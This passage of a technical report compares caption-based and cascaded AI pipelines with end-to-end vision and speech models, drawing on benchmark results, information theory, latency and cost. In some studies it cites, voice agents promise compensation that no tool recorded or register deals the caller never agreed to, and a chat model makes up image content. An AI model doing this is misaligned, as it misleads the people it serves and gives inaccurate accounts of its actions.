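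| MMMU | Vicuna-13B | 31.0 | 32.7 | 33.6 (LLaVA-1.5) | 65% |

The text helped in every case but never recovered everything. The percentages don't support a much stronger conclusion than that. The MMMU percentages come from differences of two or three points. In both GPT-4 rows, a weaker vision system wrote the descriptions, and captions from GPT-4V itself might have recovered more. The MathVista row uses GPT-4's best score without the image, which came from reasoning in words. If the program-writing method is used throughout, B is 26.0 and the share rises to 33%.

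### Where these tests stand in 2026

These scores are now dated. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024) wrote in *MM-Vet v2* that the original test was becoming inadequate for the newest models, partly because each question came with a single image. By then, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 74.2% on the original test, and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, an open successor to LLaVA, had reached 60.2%, well above MM-ReAct. The 20 systems compared on the new version included no pipelines.

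Small models have also come close to GPT-4V's early results. In *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (2025), the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 54.2% on MMMU's validation questions, where GPT-4V had scored 56.8%. Researchers still use these benchmarks, though. *Canvas-of-Thought* (2026) calls MathVista one of the most authoritative tests of its kind, and *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) compares 27 open models using questions from MathVista and MMMU-Pro, a later version of MMMU.

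Models that take images directly still make visual mistakes. When Yue and colleagues examined 150 of GPT-4V's errors on MMMU, they traced 35% to perception, more than to missing knowledge or faulty reasoning. Models that do well on established benchmarks still show consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

The strongest models now answer most such questions correctly, but not consistently. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, some with images and some without. The top five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed across repeated tries and close variants of the same task. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception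 than with text. Kelly and colleagues built the test from prompts that at least one of five recent models had already failed, so these figures don't measure the error rate in everyday use.

One of their prompts shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word. Several models get it wrong even though they receive the image. MM-ReAct's OCR tool would not have solved the problem, since it could return the letters and their positions but not their colours.

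## What is lost when an image is turned into text?

A description of an image can leave out whatever someone later asks about, and it can't contain more information about the answer than the image did. How much this lowers scores depends heavily on the questions. In one recent test, GPT-5 scored about 5 points lower on pictures of products for sale and 14 points lower on scenes for robots when it worked from captions instead of the images. On Brazil's national high school exam, however, GPT-4V did slightly better with written descriptions than with the pictures.

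### The data processing inequality

Let X be an image, T a description made from it, and Y the answer to a question about it. Information theory measures how much X reveals about Y by their mutual information,

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before seeing the image and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If the describer works only from the image, T depends on Y only through X, which gives the chain Y → X → T. The data processing inequality then states that

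I(T; Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

Processing the image cannot add information about the answer. The two sides are equal when the description keeps everything in the image that bears on the question. The words "red jacket" would have been as useful as the photograph for answering the question about the snowboarder's jacket.

It matters that the describer works only from the image, because a writer with another source, such as Concadia's Wikipedia editors, can add facts that aren't in the image.

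The inequality also applies to vectors, because an image encoder computes them from the image, so it is not a reason to prefer vectors to text. An encoder can lose small print, just as a transcript loses a speaker's tone of voice.

### Forty books

Suppose a photograph shows a shelf of 40 books, and each book is equally likely to be any of 12 colours, whatever the colours of the others. Recording one book's colour takes log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits, so recording all of them takes 40 × log₂ 12 ≈ 143 bits. Answering a question about the colour of one book takes only the 3.6 bits for that book.

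A captioner that writes before the question arrives must record all 143 bits or hope that it has picked the right books. If it gives the colours of ten, the reader will answer a question about a randomly chosen book correctly with probability

10/40 + 30/40 × 1/12 ≈ 31%.

If the captioner is first given a question about the colour of one book among 40, it can write just that colour and the reader will be right every time. Specifying which book takes only log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits.

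A caption could name the colours of forty books and still be fairly short, but the books also have titles, heights, worn spines and positions, and the captioner can't predict which of these someone will ask about. PICa's captioner had this problem, and MM-ReAct's follow-up requests only partly solved it.

*BLUEX Revisited* (2025) tests both kinds of caption on entrance exams for two Brazilian universities, Unicamp and USP. GPT-4o described every picture twice, once with the question and answer options in its prompt and once without them. Eighteen language models then answered 610 questions that had pictures, using only text. The captions written for the question were about half as long as the general ones and raised accuracy only slightly more. Average accuracy across the models was 58.8% with them, 58.3% with the general captions and 54.6% with no caption.

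This is compatible with the book example. Knowing the question helps most when a description has to leave a lot out, and an exam diagram probably contains few facts, most of which the question needs. The shorter captions did seem to suit weaker models, since eight of the nine smallest scored slightly higher with them.

### Fifty questions about every picture

*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested captions under harder conditions. It used 657 images and 33,027 multiple-choice questions, about 50 per image, so each caption had to be useful for many purposes at once. The images came from four areas: everyday photographs, documents, online shopping and "embodied AI" (scenes and tasks relevant to robots).

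Each multimodal model wrote a caption without knowing the questions. Qwen2.5-72B, a text-only language model, then answered them from the caption alone. Most questions included the option "Cannot answer from the caption", which scored slightly more than a random guess would on average, so a caption that omitted a fact lowered the score less than one that got it wrong. For comparison, seven of the multimodal models also answered the questions directly from the images.

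To remove questions that didn't need the picture, Yang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B answer each question ten times without a caption and discarded those it answered correctly more often than expected by chance.

The table gives the number of percentage points each model lost when captions replaced images.

| Captioning model | Everyday photographs | Documents | Online shopping | Robotics scenes | Average |
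|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 13.8 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.0 | 10.1 | 5.0 | 15.8 | 10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.4 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 29.1 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 4.9 | 17.0 | 11.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 34.1 | 28.7 | 25.0 | 41.8 | 32.4 |

The strong proprietary models lost 9.2 to 16.4 percentage points on average, and the open ones lost 11 to 32.4. All seven models lost the most on robotics scenes. GPT-5 had the smallest average loss, but its error rate still rose from about 2% with the images to about 11% with text.

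Much of the loss came from captions leaving out details that the models could recognise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B were only 1.1 points apart when they answered from the images, but 17.2 points apart when Qwen answered from their captions.

Asking for longer captions improved scores only up to a point. When the prompt changed from "a very short caption" to "Describe this image in detail", the average caption grew from 21 words to 317 and scores rose by about 34 points. Asking for a very long caption raised the average to 471 words but added only 0.35 points. The longer captions helped most with the structure of documents and the text on product pages, which the short ones had left out. They helped less with robotics scenes, where they still omitted details about the activity and the task.

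Yang and colleagues also tried giving the models a list of the kinds of information the questions would cover, but a list of general topics is evidently a poor substitute for the actual question. The captions got worse in 23 of 25 categories, and scores fell by an average of 10.8 points compared with the long captions. Many models filled in the list like a form, with a few words under each heading. GPT-5's score on documents fell from 90.0% to 72.4%.

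The text interface doesn't account for all of these losses. The captioner didn't know the questions, so the test is weak evidence about a pipeline that can request a new description. A different model, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen, answered from the captions and made some of the errors itself. GPT-5 was more accurate with the same captions, but the researchers used Qwen because GPT-5 was about a hundred times slower. For a small model such as LLaVA-OneVision-7B, though, having a much larger model answer the questions may have made the loss look smaller.

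GPT-5's and Gemini's scores from images are also somewhat inflated, because a question entered the test automatically only if both models picked the expected answer from the image. People reviewed the other questions.

### Which visual tasks resist description?

Some visual judgements are hard to put into words, even for someone who knows the question in advance. *BLINK* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tests 14 tasks of this kind with 3,807 multiple-choice questions. People answer most of them almost at once and are right 95.7% of the time.

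To find out whether captions were enough, they had GPT-4V write a detailed description of each image, including the positions of any marked points, without tailoring it to the question. A text-only version of GPT-4 then answered from the description. They did the same for two existing tests, and the results were very different:

- On MMBench, a general test of multimodal models, the captions scored 5.7 points higher than GPT-4V did with the images.
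- On MMMU, the college-level test, the captions scored 47.2%, which was 9.6 points below GPT-4V.
- On BLINK, the captions did no better than random guessing.

One MMBench question asks why a hummingbird is called ruby-throated. A caption only has to identify the bird, because GPT-4 can explain the name from general knowledge.

The MMMU result can also be used to estimate how much captions help GPT-4, which Yue and colleagues did not test. If their score of 33.8% for GPT-4 without images is comparable, captions recovered about 58% of the benefit of the images. The estimate is rough because it combines different versions of GPT-4 and different sets of questions.

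In six of BLINK's tasks, specialised vision models did far better than GPT-4V. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | What the question asks | Chance | GPT-4V | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual correspondence | Which point in a second photograph is the same spot? | 25.0 | 33.7 | 96.5 |
| Relative depth | Which of two points is closer? | 50.0 | 59.7 | 97.6 |
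| Multi-view reasoning | Did the camera move left or right? | 50.0 | 55.6 | 90.2 |
| Relative reflectance | Which surface is darker, ignoring shadows? | 33.3 | 38.8 | 77.6 |
| Semantic correspondence | Which point is the matching part of a similar object? | 25.0 | 28.8 | 71.2 |
| Forensic detection | Which of four pictures is a real photograph? | 25.0 | 34.1 | 68.9 |

Fu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the imprecision of language. A caption can mention a table and a window, but it is hard to describe one spot on the table precisely enough for a reader to find it in a photograph taken from another angle. Fitting a missing piece into a picture requires matching colour, shape and texture with similar precision.

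However, the caption experiment doesn't prove that text was the problem, because GPT-4V, which wrote the captions, also did poorly when it had the images. It scored 51.3% on BLINK, where random guessing would have scored 38.1%. If it judged depth badly, it couldn't describe depth reliably. In 20% of the 140 errors examined, GPT-4V got the location of a marked circle wrong, and its captions could easily repeat that mistake.

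More recent work suggests that text can convey some of these judgements if something better than a general captioner writes it. Janjua, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues*, used specialised models to analyse BLINK images and ordinary code to convert their output to text. For depth, the code divides the image into a grid and lists each cell's position, its smallest and largest depth values, and which of its neighbours it is in front of. GPT-5 Mini receives this text and the coordinates of the marked points, so it can look up the right cells and compare them.

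On a harder version of the depth task, GPT-5 Mini scored 52.4% from the photograph alone and 65.1% when it also received the depth map as a picture. With the text summary instead of the map, it scored 81.5%. For multi-view reasoning, where the text recorded whether each part of the scene had moved left or right, the corresponding scores were 41.4%, 45.1% and 86.5%. The model scored much higher with the text on both tasks, although the text came from the same kind of tool output as the pictures.

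GPT-5 Mini could not have written these summaries itself. When Janjua and colleagues gave it a depth map and asked it to fill in the values, it got the order of the cells roughly right on a three-by-three grid. On finer grids, its ordering soon bore almost no relation to the real one. The model failed at reading the picture, before language was involved.

GPT-5 Mini still received the original photographs, so the experiment is not a return to pipelines without images. The researchers also chose a suitable tool for each task, so the descriptions were made for a known kind of question. The summary of left and right movement nearly gives the answer. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that text cannot express depth or movement.

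### The exam where captions did better

*Evaluating GPT-4's Vision Capabilities on Brazilian University Admission Exams* (Pires, Almeida and colleagues, 2023) tested the same model, GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, on images and on descriptions of them. The questions came from the 2022 and 2023 editions of ENEM, Brazil's national high school exam. Each edition had 179 usable questions, 44 of which required understanding an image.

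| What the model received | ENEM 2022 | ENEM 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions without images | 72.6% | 80.5% |
| Questions with images | 79.3% | 86.0% |
| Questions with written descriptions | 81.0% | 89.9% |

The descriptions produced better results than the images in both years, by three questions in 2022 and seven in 2023. Four of the seven were in mathematics. These differences are small, but they show that a description can be at least as useful to a model as the image.

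The descriptions were unusually good. People wrote them for a version of the exam for candidates with visual impairments, in which someone reads the descriptions aloud, so they were meant to contain what a candidate needed to answer. The comparison is therefore between GPT-4's vision and a careful human describer, and it doesn't show how a vector interface compares with an automatic captioner. Pires and colleagues concluded that the vision model had room for improvement, which seems right.

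The results also depended on how capable the language model was. Using the image descriptions, the text-only GPT-4 scored 90.5% on the 2023 exam, higher than GPT-4 Turbo with Vision did using the images. GPT-3.5 gained only about two points from the same descriptions, and its score in natural sciences fell.

Later studies of Brazilian exams don't repeat the comparison between captions and the original pictures. *BLUEX Revisited* compares captions only with having no caption. *BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models exam questions that require written answers, and replaced every picture with a caption that Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote for that question. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came first with 9.10 out of 10, so captions evidently didn't prevent a very high score. Questions with pictures scored 0.54 points lower on average than those without, but because no model received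 the actual pictures, the study can't show whether the captions lowered the scores or the questions were harder.

In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026), models predicted how hard ENEM questions would be and made moderately larger errors when text had replaced a diagram or table. The study attributes this to lost information, but it didn't test the models on the original images either.

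### Why the inequality doesn't pick a winner

On MMBench, GPT-4 did better with GPT-4V's captions than GPT-4V did with its own vectors, V. This appears to violate the data processing inequality. GPT-4V wrote the captions from those vectors, so the chain was Y → X → V → T, and the captions can't have contained more information about the answers than the vectors did.

There is no contradiction, because mutual information measures what an ideal reader with unlimited computing power could learn. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a version for limited readers. Let 𝒱 be the set of prediction methods available to the reader. Then

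H_𝒱(Y | X) = the lowest average value of −log f[x](y) for any method f in 𝒱,

where f[x](y) is the probability that the method gives to the correct answer y after receiving x. The usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty:

I_𝒱(X → Y) = H_𝒱(Y | nothing) − H_𝒱(Y | X).

Processing can increase this quantity. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. In principle it contains all the information in the decrypted text, but a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing from it until it is decrypted. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the same measure to datasets, likewise explains that processing can make existing information easier to use without creating any.

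In the bookshelf example, a caption could tell a model more than the photograph does if the model's encoder blurs neighbouring books together. Suppose the model can only narrow a book's colour down to four equally likely options from the photograph. It then gains log₂ 12 − log₂ 4 ≈ 1.6 bits. An accurate caption that names the colour gives it all 3.6 bits, which the photograph also contained but the encoder did not fully preserve.

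On MMBench, the text-only GPT-4 may have been better at reasoning than GPT-4V. Writing a full description first may also have brought out details that GPT-4V didn't use when it answered directly. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. On the ENEM exams, the same model read both versions, so the advantage probably came from the people who wrote the descriptions.

When the text and the vectors come from different systems, the inequality limits each to the information in the image but doesn't rank them. Either may keep more of what matters, depending on the quality of the captioner and the encoder. Developers can also change which one does, for example by training a captioner to help a particular reasoning model.

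The inequality gives a reason to keep the original image, since no later reasoning can recover a detail that the description and the vectors both lost. *BLINK-Twice* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 multimodal models on pictures that are easy to misread, such as one where a dog blocks a man's face and looks like a mask. The models did better when they could examine the picture again over several turns than when they looked once and then reasoned only in words.

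## How much did delay and running cost matter?

Delay was a strong reason to replace the first voice pipelines, but it explains much less of the move away from image pipelines. ChatGPT's three-model voice cascade took an average of 5.4 seconds to answer with GPT-4, and OpenAI reported an average of 0.32 seconds for GPT-4o. By 2026 some cascades answered about as quickly as speech-to-speech models, which take in and produce audio directly, and the cheapest cascades cost much less to run.

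### Adding up the steps

A system can't finish before the slowest chain of steps that depend on one another. If step i takes tᵢ seconds, the total delay is

T = the largest sum of tᵢ along any chain of dependent steps.

Suppose, for illustration, that each controller call takes 3 seconds and each expert call takes 1 second. A request that needs two experts in turn takes three controller calls: one to request the first expert, one to read its result and request the second, and one to write the answer. The total delay is 3 + 1 + 3 + 1 + 3 = 11 seconds. An end-to-end model that answers in a single 3-second call finishes 8 seconds earlier.

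Faster experts would hardly help, since the controller calls take 9 of the 11 seconds. Running the experts in parallel helps more, as long as the second doesn't need the first one's result. The controller can then request both at once, which cuts the delay to 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 seconds. Most of that saving is the 3 seconds for the controller call that is no longer needed, and running the experts at the same time saves the remaining second. Parallel experts also gave HuggingGPT only a limited benefit, because its main language model calls still had to run one after another.

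Streaming, in which each step passes on its output while still producing it, shortens the wait for the first words. If the last controller call produces its first word after half a second, the user can start reading after 8.5 seconds instead of 11. Streaming the earlier calls saves little time, because the program needs a complete request before it can run an expert.

The pipelines' creators knew that delay was a problem. Wu and colleagues listed "limited real-time capabilities" among Visual ChatGPT's weaknesses, since one request could call several visual models. They also expected that adding automatic checks of its results would make it significantly slower. Shen and colleagues wrote that HuggingGPT's repeated calls to the language model increased its response time. Neither group measured the delay, and the best measurements come from speech.

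### From 5.4 seconds to 0.32

OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) reports that the old Voice Mode had an average delay of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. GPT-4o could respond in as little as 232 milliseconds and averaged 320 milliseconds, which OpenAI compared to human response times in conversation.

Removing the text interface probably accounts for only part of this improvement. Both versions of Voice Mode used the same three-step design, but the GPT-4 version was 2.6 seconds slower. If the other two models were the same, the choice of language model accounted for nearly half of its 5.4-second delay. GPT-4o also ran twice as fast as GPT-4 Turbo in OpenAI's API.

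The arrangement of the steps also added delay. Uberti and Malkani (2026), who work at OpenAI, explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that the three stages of earlier cascades ran in series. Before the language model could start, a small model called a turn detector had to decide that the user had finished speaking. If it decided too early, it cut the user off, and if it waited too long, the reply felt slow. They add that OpenAI's first speech-to-speech models still depended on a turn detector.

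OpenAI also complained that GPT-4 lost information because it received only a transcript. It couldn't directly observe tone, background noise or multiple speakers. For example, "Great, another meeting" looks the same in a transcript whether the speaker is pleased or annoyed. GPT-4 also couldn't laugh, sing or express emotion in its replies.

### How quickly cascades caught up

Engineers made cascades faster by overlapping the stages. A speech recogniser can transcribe while the user is still talking, and in *ChipChat* (2025) the language model sends each token of its reply to the speech synthesiser as soon as the token is ready. The delay before the first sound then depends on how soon each stage produces usable output, which can be much sooner than it finishes. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) budgets 150 to 300 milliseconds for transcribing the speech and detecting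 its end, about 500 for the language model's first token, and 100 to 200 for the first audio, a total of 0.75 to 1 second.

Developers can also hide some of the delay that tools add. In *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (2026), a program reads the partial transcript, guesses which search the language model will need, and starts it before the user finishes speaking. When the language model requests the search, the system checks whether it already has the result. This works only for requests that the program can predict from the first part of a sentence.

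Five comparisons from 2026 give mixed results on the remaining gap. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) compares a streamed cascade with the speech-to-speech model Qwen3-Omni, and *Conversation Coach* (2026) compares two versions of a system for practising difficult workplace conversations. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 recordings of people making requests that require tools. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that negotiate freight prices. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated calls to an electricity company.

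| Comparison | Time measured until | Cascades | Speech-to-speech models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* | First audio | 0.76 s | 0.70 s |
| *Conversation Coach* | First audio | 4.2 s | 1.4 s |
| Popoca Moran and colleagues | Start of a substantive reply | 2.62 and 3.09 s | 2.44 s |
| Meyer and colleagues | Start of the agent's speech | 1.96 to 5.28 s | 1.62 to 2.66 s |
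| Lin and colleagues | The answer itself, after using tools | 10.12 s | 4.25 to 8.40 s |

The rows can't be compared with one another because the tasks differed and timing stopped at different points. Within each row, the fastest system was a speech-to-speech model, but its lead over the fastest cascade ranged from a twentieth of a second to almost six seconds. The slowest cascade, tested by Lin and colleagues, combined Whisper, GPT-4o and a speech synthesiser. It took 10.12 seconds, 8.78 of them before its first word.

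### What callers were waiting for

Popoca Moran and colleagues give the clearest breakdown of the delay. They used a program to play the same recorded lines to two cascades, built with the Pipecat and LiveKit frameworks, and to GPT-Live, an OpenAI speech model. The program timed replies from the listener's side over 77 calls per system.

Transcription added almost nothing to the wait. The recogniser ran while the turn detector was still checking whether the caller had finished, and the transcript was ready before that check ended in at least 99% of responses. LiveKit was slower than Pipecat mainly because its audio travelled to a cloud server and back, while Pipecat ran on the same computer as the test program. Without the travel time, the two were almost equally fast.

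GPT-Live's lead of 0.17 seconds over Pipecat was too small to distinguish from chance. On replies that didn't involve a tool, Pipecat was faster, at 1.81 seconds compared with 2.15 for GPT-Live. A tool call added about a second in all three systems, so direct access to the audio didn't remove that delay. GPT-Live often covered it by starting to talk before the result came back. The drawback was that in 61 of its 77 calls it mentioned some form of non-monetary compensation that the tool had not recorded, compared with 16 and 20 calls for the two cascades.

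The study also gives reason for caution about OpenAI's figure of 320 milliseconds for GPT-4o. OpenAI has published a delay of about 0.8 seconds for GPT-Live, which roughly matched the model's timestamps. But callers waited 2.44 seconds, largely because the audio spent about 1.4 seconds in the network and OpenAI's service. OpenAI didn't specify in the GPT-4o announcement where along that path it measured the delay.

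### Hearing the words and finishing the task

For the cascades in the freight test, mishearing sums of money was a more serious problem than delay. They misheard about 13% of the sums, while GPT-Live misheard 2.9%. In one recorded line, the caller said "eighteen thousand... no, eighteen thousand five hundred". The recogniser usually dropped the "five hundred", and the language model then negotiated from the wrong number.

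A correct transcript could mislead the language model too. In one call, the caller wanted 18,000 pesos, and the Pipecat agent was starting to offer about 16,500 when it was interrupted by an "ok" of the kind people say to show they are listening. The agent stopped speaking and registered a deal at 16,500. Its text log showed its whole message, including a closing question about whether they had agreed, followed by "Ok.", although the caller had heard only the beginning. An "ok" of this kind closed a deal in 3 of 15 Pipecat calls, 2 of 15 LiveKit calls and no GPT-Live calls. The numbers are small and the frameworks used default settings, but these calls show that a transcript can lose the timing of speech as well as its tone.

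Speech-to-speech models often did better than cascades on whole tasks, but not always. In the test by Lin and colleagues, GPT-Realtime completed 60% of the tasks. The cascade completed 45%, which was more than two of the five speech-to-speech models did. It did worst when people corrected themselves mid-sentence, completing 18% of those tasks compared with GPT-Realtime's 59%. In *Conversation Coach*, however, all four language models acting as judges rated the slower cascade higher for staying in role and for authenticity. That cascade used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a stronger language model may explain the difference.

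The results from Meyer and colleagues show that much depends on the rest of the system. Callers made two to four requests each, sometimes over background noise, and the agent had to handle every request correctly.

| System | Design | Calls completed | Median delay | Cost per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice | Speech-to-speech | 44.7% | 2.64 s | $0.210 |
| GPT-Live 1 | Speech-to-speech | 39.2% | 1.62 s | $0.192 |
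| OpenAI Realtime 2.1 | Speech-to-speech | 37.9% | 2.12 s | $0.633 |
| ElevenLabs | Cascade, sold as one service | 36.4% | 2.18 s | $0.272 |
| LiveKit | Cascade | 29.4% | 2.96 s | $0.077 |
| Hugging Face | Cascade | 19.0% | 5.28 s | $0.053 |
| Pipecat | Cascade | 17.3% | 1.96 s | $0.109 |

The ElevenLabs, LiveKit and Pipecat systems all used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini, yet one completed more than twice as many calls as another. Pipecat came last of the 14 systems tested. In *VAmoS Bench* (2026), an earlier set of simpler calls about credit cards, a Pipecat cascade with the same language model came first, with 71.0%. Such rankings are weak evidence about the two designs in general, especially as the speech-to-speech systems used other, often newer, models. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 systems, including both kinds and some hybrids. None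 had pass rates above 50% for both accuracy and conversation quality.

### Do speech models transcribe internally?

A speech model may receive the audio directly and still use little more than the words. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, measures what a transcript leaves out as

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y),

where A is the audio, T the transcript and Y the correct answer. If ΔI is close to zero, as it should be for a question about the topic of a news story, a speech model and a cascade with the same language model should give the same answers and make the same mistakes.

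To test this, Billa built a matching cascade for each of three open speech models by pairing Whisper with the language model inside it. One of the three, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its cascade on news topics. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.93 out of 1, and when both were wrong they chose the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio's agreement with its cascade was lower, between 0.54 and 0.85 on the three tasks where the words alone should be enough.

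Billa also examined the internal vectors of Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. Words from the transcript became easier to detect in later layers, and removing the directions that predicted text cut accuracy to almost zero. Removing the same number of random directions reduced accuracy far less on most tasks. This supports the idea of an internal transcript, but the result may overstate the evidence for it. Accuracy on a two-way choice fell to zero, although guessing would give about 50%, so the procedure probably also damaged the models' ability to answer at all.

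Models with direct access to the audio did not always outperform cascades. In recognising emotions in dialogue from the television series *Friends*, a Whisper cascade scored 51.8%, three open speech models scored between 30.2% and 43.6%, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 51.9%. Gemini did better on sarcasm, scoring 68.1% to the cascade's 60.0%, but the cascade coped better with noise. When background voices were as loud as the speaker, the cascade's accuracy at judging whether a review was positive fell by 2.6 points, while Gemini's fell by 10.2.

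These models are older than the best ones of late 2026, and Billa used synthetic voices for the tasks that needed only words. In tests by Meyer and colleagues, Grok Voice and GPT-Live performed best with a television in the background, so the weakness in noise may be specific to particular models rather than general to speech-to-speech models.

### What each design costs to run

The three cheapest systems that Meyer and colleagues tested were all cascades. The gap narrows when cost is measured per successful call, because the cheaper systems failed more often. Each successful call cost $0.22 with the Hugging Face cascade and $0.26 with LiveKit, about $0.47 with the three leading speech-to-speech systems, and $1.62 and $1.72 with the two OpenAI Realtime models. These figures exclude telephone and hosting charges.

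Part of the difference comes from how makers charge for audio. For each reply from their speech-to-speech models, OpenAI and Google bill the customer for the whole session so far, including earlier audio. In a conversation of ten equally long exchanges, with no discount for repeated input, the customer pays for 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 exchanges' worth of input. A cascade's language model also reprocesses the conversation, but as text, and the recogniser processes each stretch of audio only once.

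A good text description of an image can need more processing than the image itself. Each word or image vector takes up room in the language model's input, and a detailed caption can run to hundreds of words, whereas Flamingo and BLIP-2 represented a picture with a few dozen vectors. A description saves money mainly when a developer can write it once and reuse it for many questions. GPT-3 fees had limited the tests in Socratic Models, and the controller systems also needed several paid language model calls per request. They had to run the expert models too, and Visual ChatGPT needed four Nvidia V100 processors to hold its full set. Meanwhile, direct image input was getting cheaper, as OpenAI launched GPT-4o at half the API price of GPT-4 Turbo.

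Long reasoning adds to the cost and delay of either design. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that GPT-Realtime-2 takes 1.12 seconds to produce its first audio with minimal reasoning and 2.33 seconds with high reasoning. Customers usually pay for the extra reasoning tokens.

### Why cascades survived

Cascades never disappeared from voice products. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes most voice agents as cascades, and *LTS-VoiceAgent* (2026) calls the design dominant in applications that need strong reasoning and control. With a cascade, a developer can use the best available language model without waiting for a speech version of it.

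OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* still recommends a cascade, which it calls a "chained" pipeline, when each stage needs to be visible or replaceable. A company might want to store the transcript, check a request against its policies, and generate speech only once the system has an approved answer. OpenAI recommends a speech-to-speech model for conversations that should feel immediate, with interruptions and natural turn-taking.

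GPT-Live combines the two approaches. Its voice model listens and speaks continuously, and passes harder reasoning and tool use to a separate model. In the freight test, that model worked from a transcript and returned text for GPT-Live to speak. The text step is still slow, but the conversation can continue while it runs.

### Why delay mattered less for images

Delay explains much of GPT-4o's appeal for voice in 2024, since a pause of several seconds disrupts a conversation. It is a weaker reason to choose a speech-to-speech model in 2026, when a well-built cascade can start speaking in under a second. Better recognition of spoken details and handling of interruptions now matter at least as much, and developers have to weigh them against cost and control.

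The order in which OpenAI changed ChatGPT also suggests that delay wasn't the main reason for direct image input. ChatGPT began taking images directly while its voice conversations still ran as a cascade, although delay is more disruptive in speech. The timing partly reflects which models were ready. Still, people can tolerate waiting a few seconds for an answer about a photograph, and OpenAI later made some of those answers slower on purpose by letting o3 crop and re-examine the picture before replying.

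## What made the pipelines hard to build and maintain?

The pipelines needed a language model to write every tool name, file path and format exactly as a program required, and the models of 2023 often got these wrong. Newer models and stricter software have made such failures much rarer. The design itself also means that an early mistake can spoil every later step, and that ordinary training can't use a wrong final answer to correct the earlier models. End-to-end models avoid the training problem, but they need large sets of paired data, and usually more training when a developer replaces the language model.

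### Names and formats

A program can't open a file whose name is slightly wrong. Wu and colleagues warned that ChatGPT might invent file names, so they wrote rules against it into Visual ChatGPT's prompt. Besides cutting parts of the tool descriptions, they tried removing these general rules and the naming system:

| What they removed | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| The rule to be strict about file names | ChatGPT referred to files less accurately |
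| The rule to follow a fixed reasoning format | The program could not parse the output |
| The rule to stay loyal to the tools' results | ChatGPT made up the content of images |
| Unique names for uploaded files | A later reference could lead to the wrong picture |

Each test was a single sample conversation, so it shows that a rule could matter but not how often.

Some formats were fragile even when ChatGPT followed them. The tool for replacing objects expected the image path, the object to remove and the object to add on one line, separated by commas. If the user wanted to replace "the small, red cup", the extra comma would make it unclear where each part ended. HuggingGPT used JSON, which avoids this problem, but Shen and colleagues reported that the language model sometimes failed to follow its instructions, which caused errors in the program.

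Software has largely solved the format problem. HuggingGPT made the characters that JSON needs slightly more probable, but constrained decoding, which OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains, rules out every invalid token. The developer supplies a schema, a formal list of the permitted fields and value types, and the program converts it into a grammar. After each token, the program works out which tokens the grammar allows next and sets the probability of all others to zero. If the only permitted field is "value" and the model has written `{"val`, it can't open another bracket.

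On OpenAI's test of complex schemas, a GPT-4 model from June 2023 followed the required format less than 40% of the time. Training brought a newer model to 93%, and adding constrained decoding raised that to 100%. The output can still break the format if the model refuses a request or reaches its length limit, and a correctly formatted call can still contain the wrong file name.

A program can also check a call after the model has written it. The method in *Try, Check and Retry* (2026) accepts a call only if the tool exists, the argument names match, all required arguments are present, and each value has the right type. This catches calls to invented tools, but not calls to a real tool that does the wrong job.

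Some models now invent tool names much more often than others. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) compared two models on 309 tasks that involved operating a computer. The reasoning model invented no tool names, while the other invented 97, all in two tasks.

### Choosing a tool from its description

A controller learns what a tool does mainly from its description. Visual ChatGPT had separate tools for detecting edges, straight lines, soft boundaries and sketches, and any of the four might suit a request for an outline. Wu and colleagues wrote that making such descriptions distinct took a lot of time and required expertise in both computer vision and language processing. Yang and colleagues also listed manual prompt-writing among MM-ReAct's limitations, and noted that the system could fail if it lacked the tool a question needed. Adding the missing tool solved that problem, but the controller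 could then confuse the new tool's description with the others.

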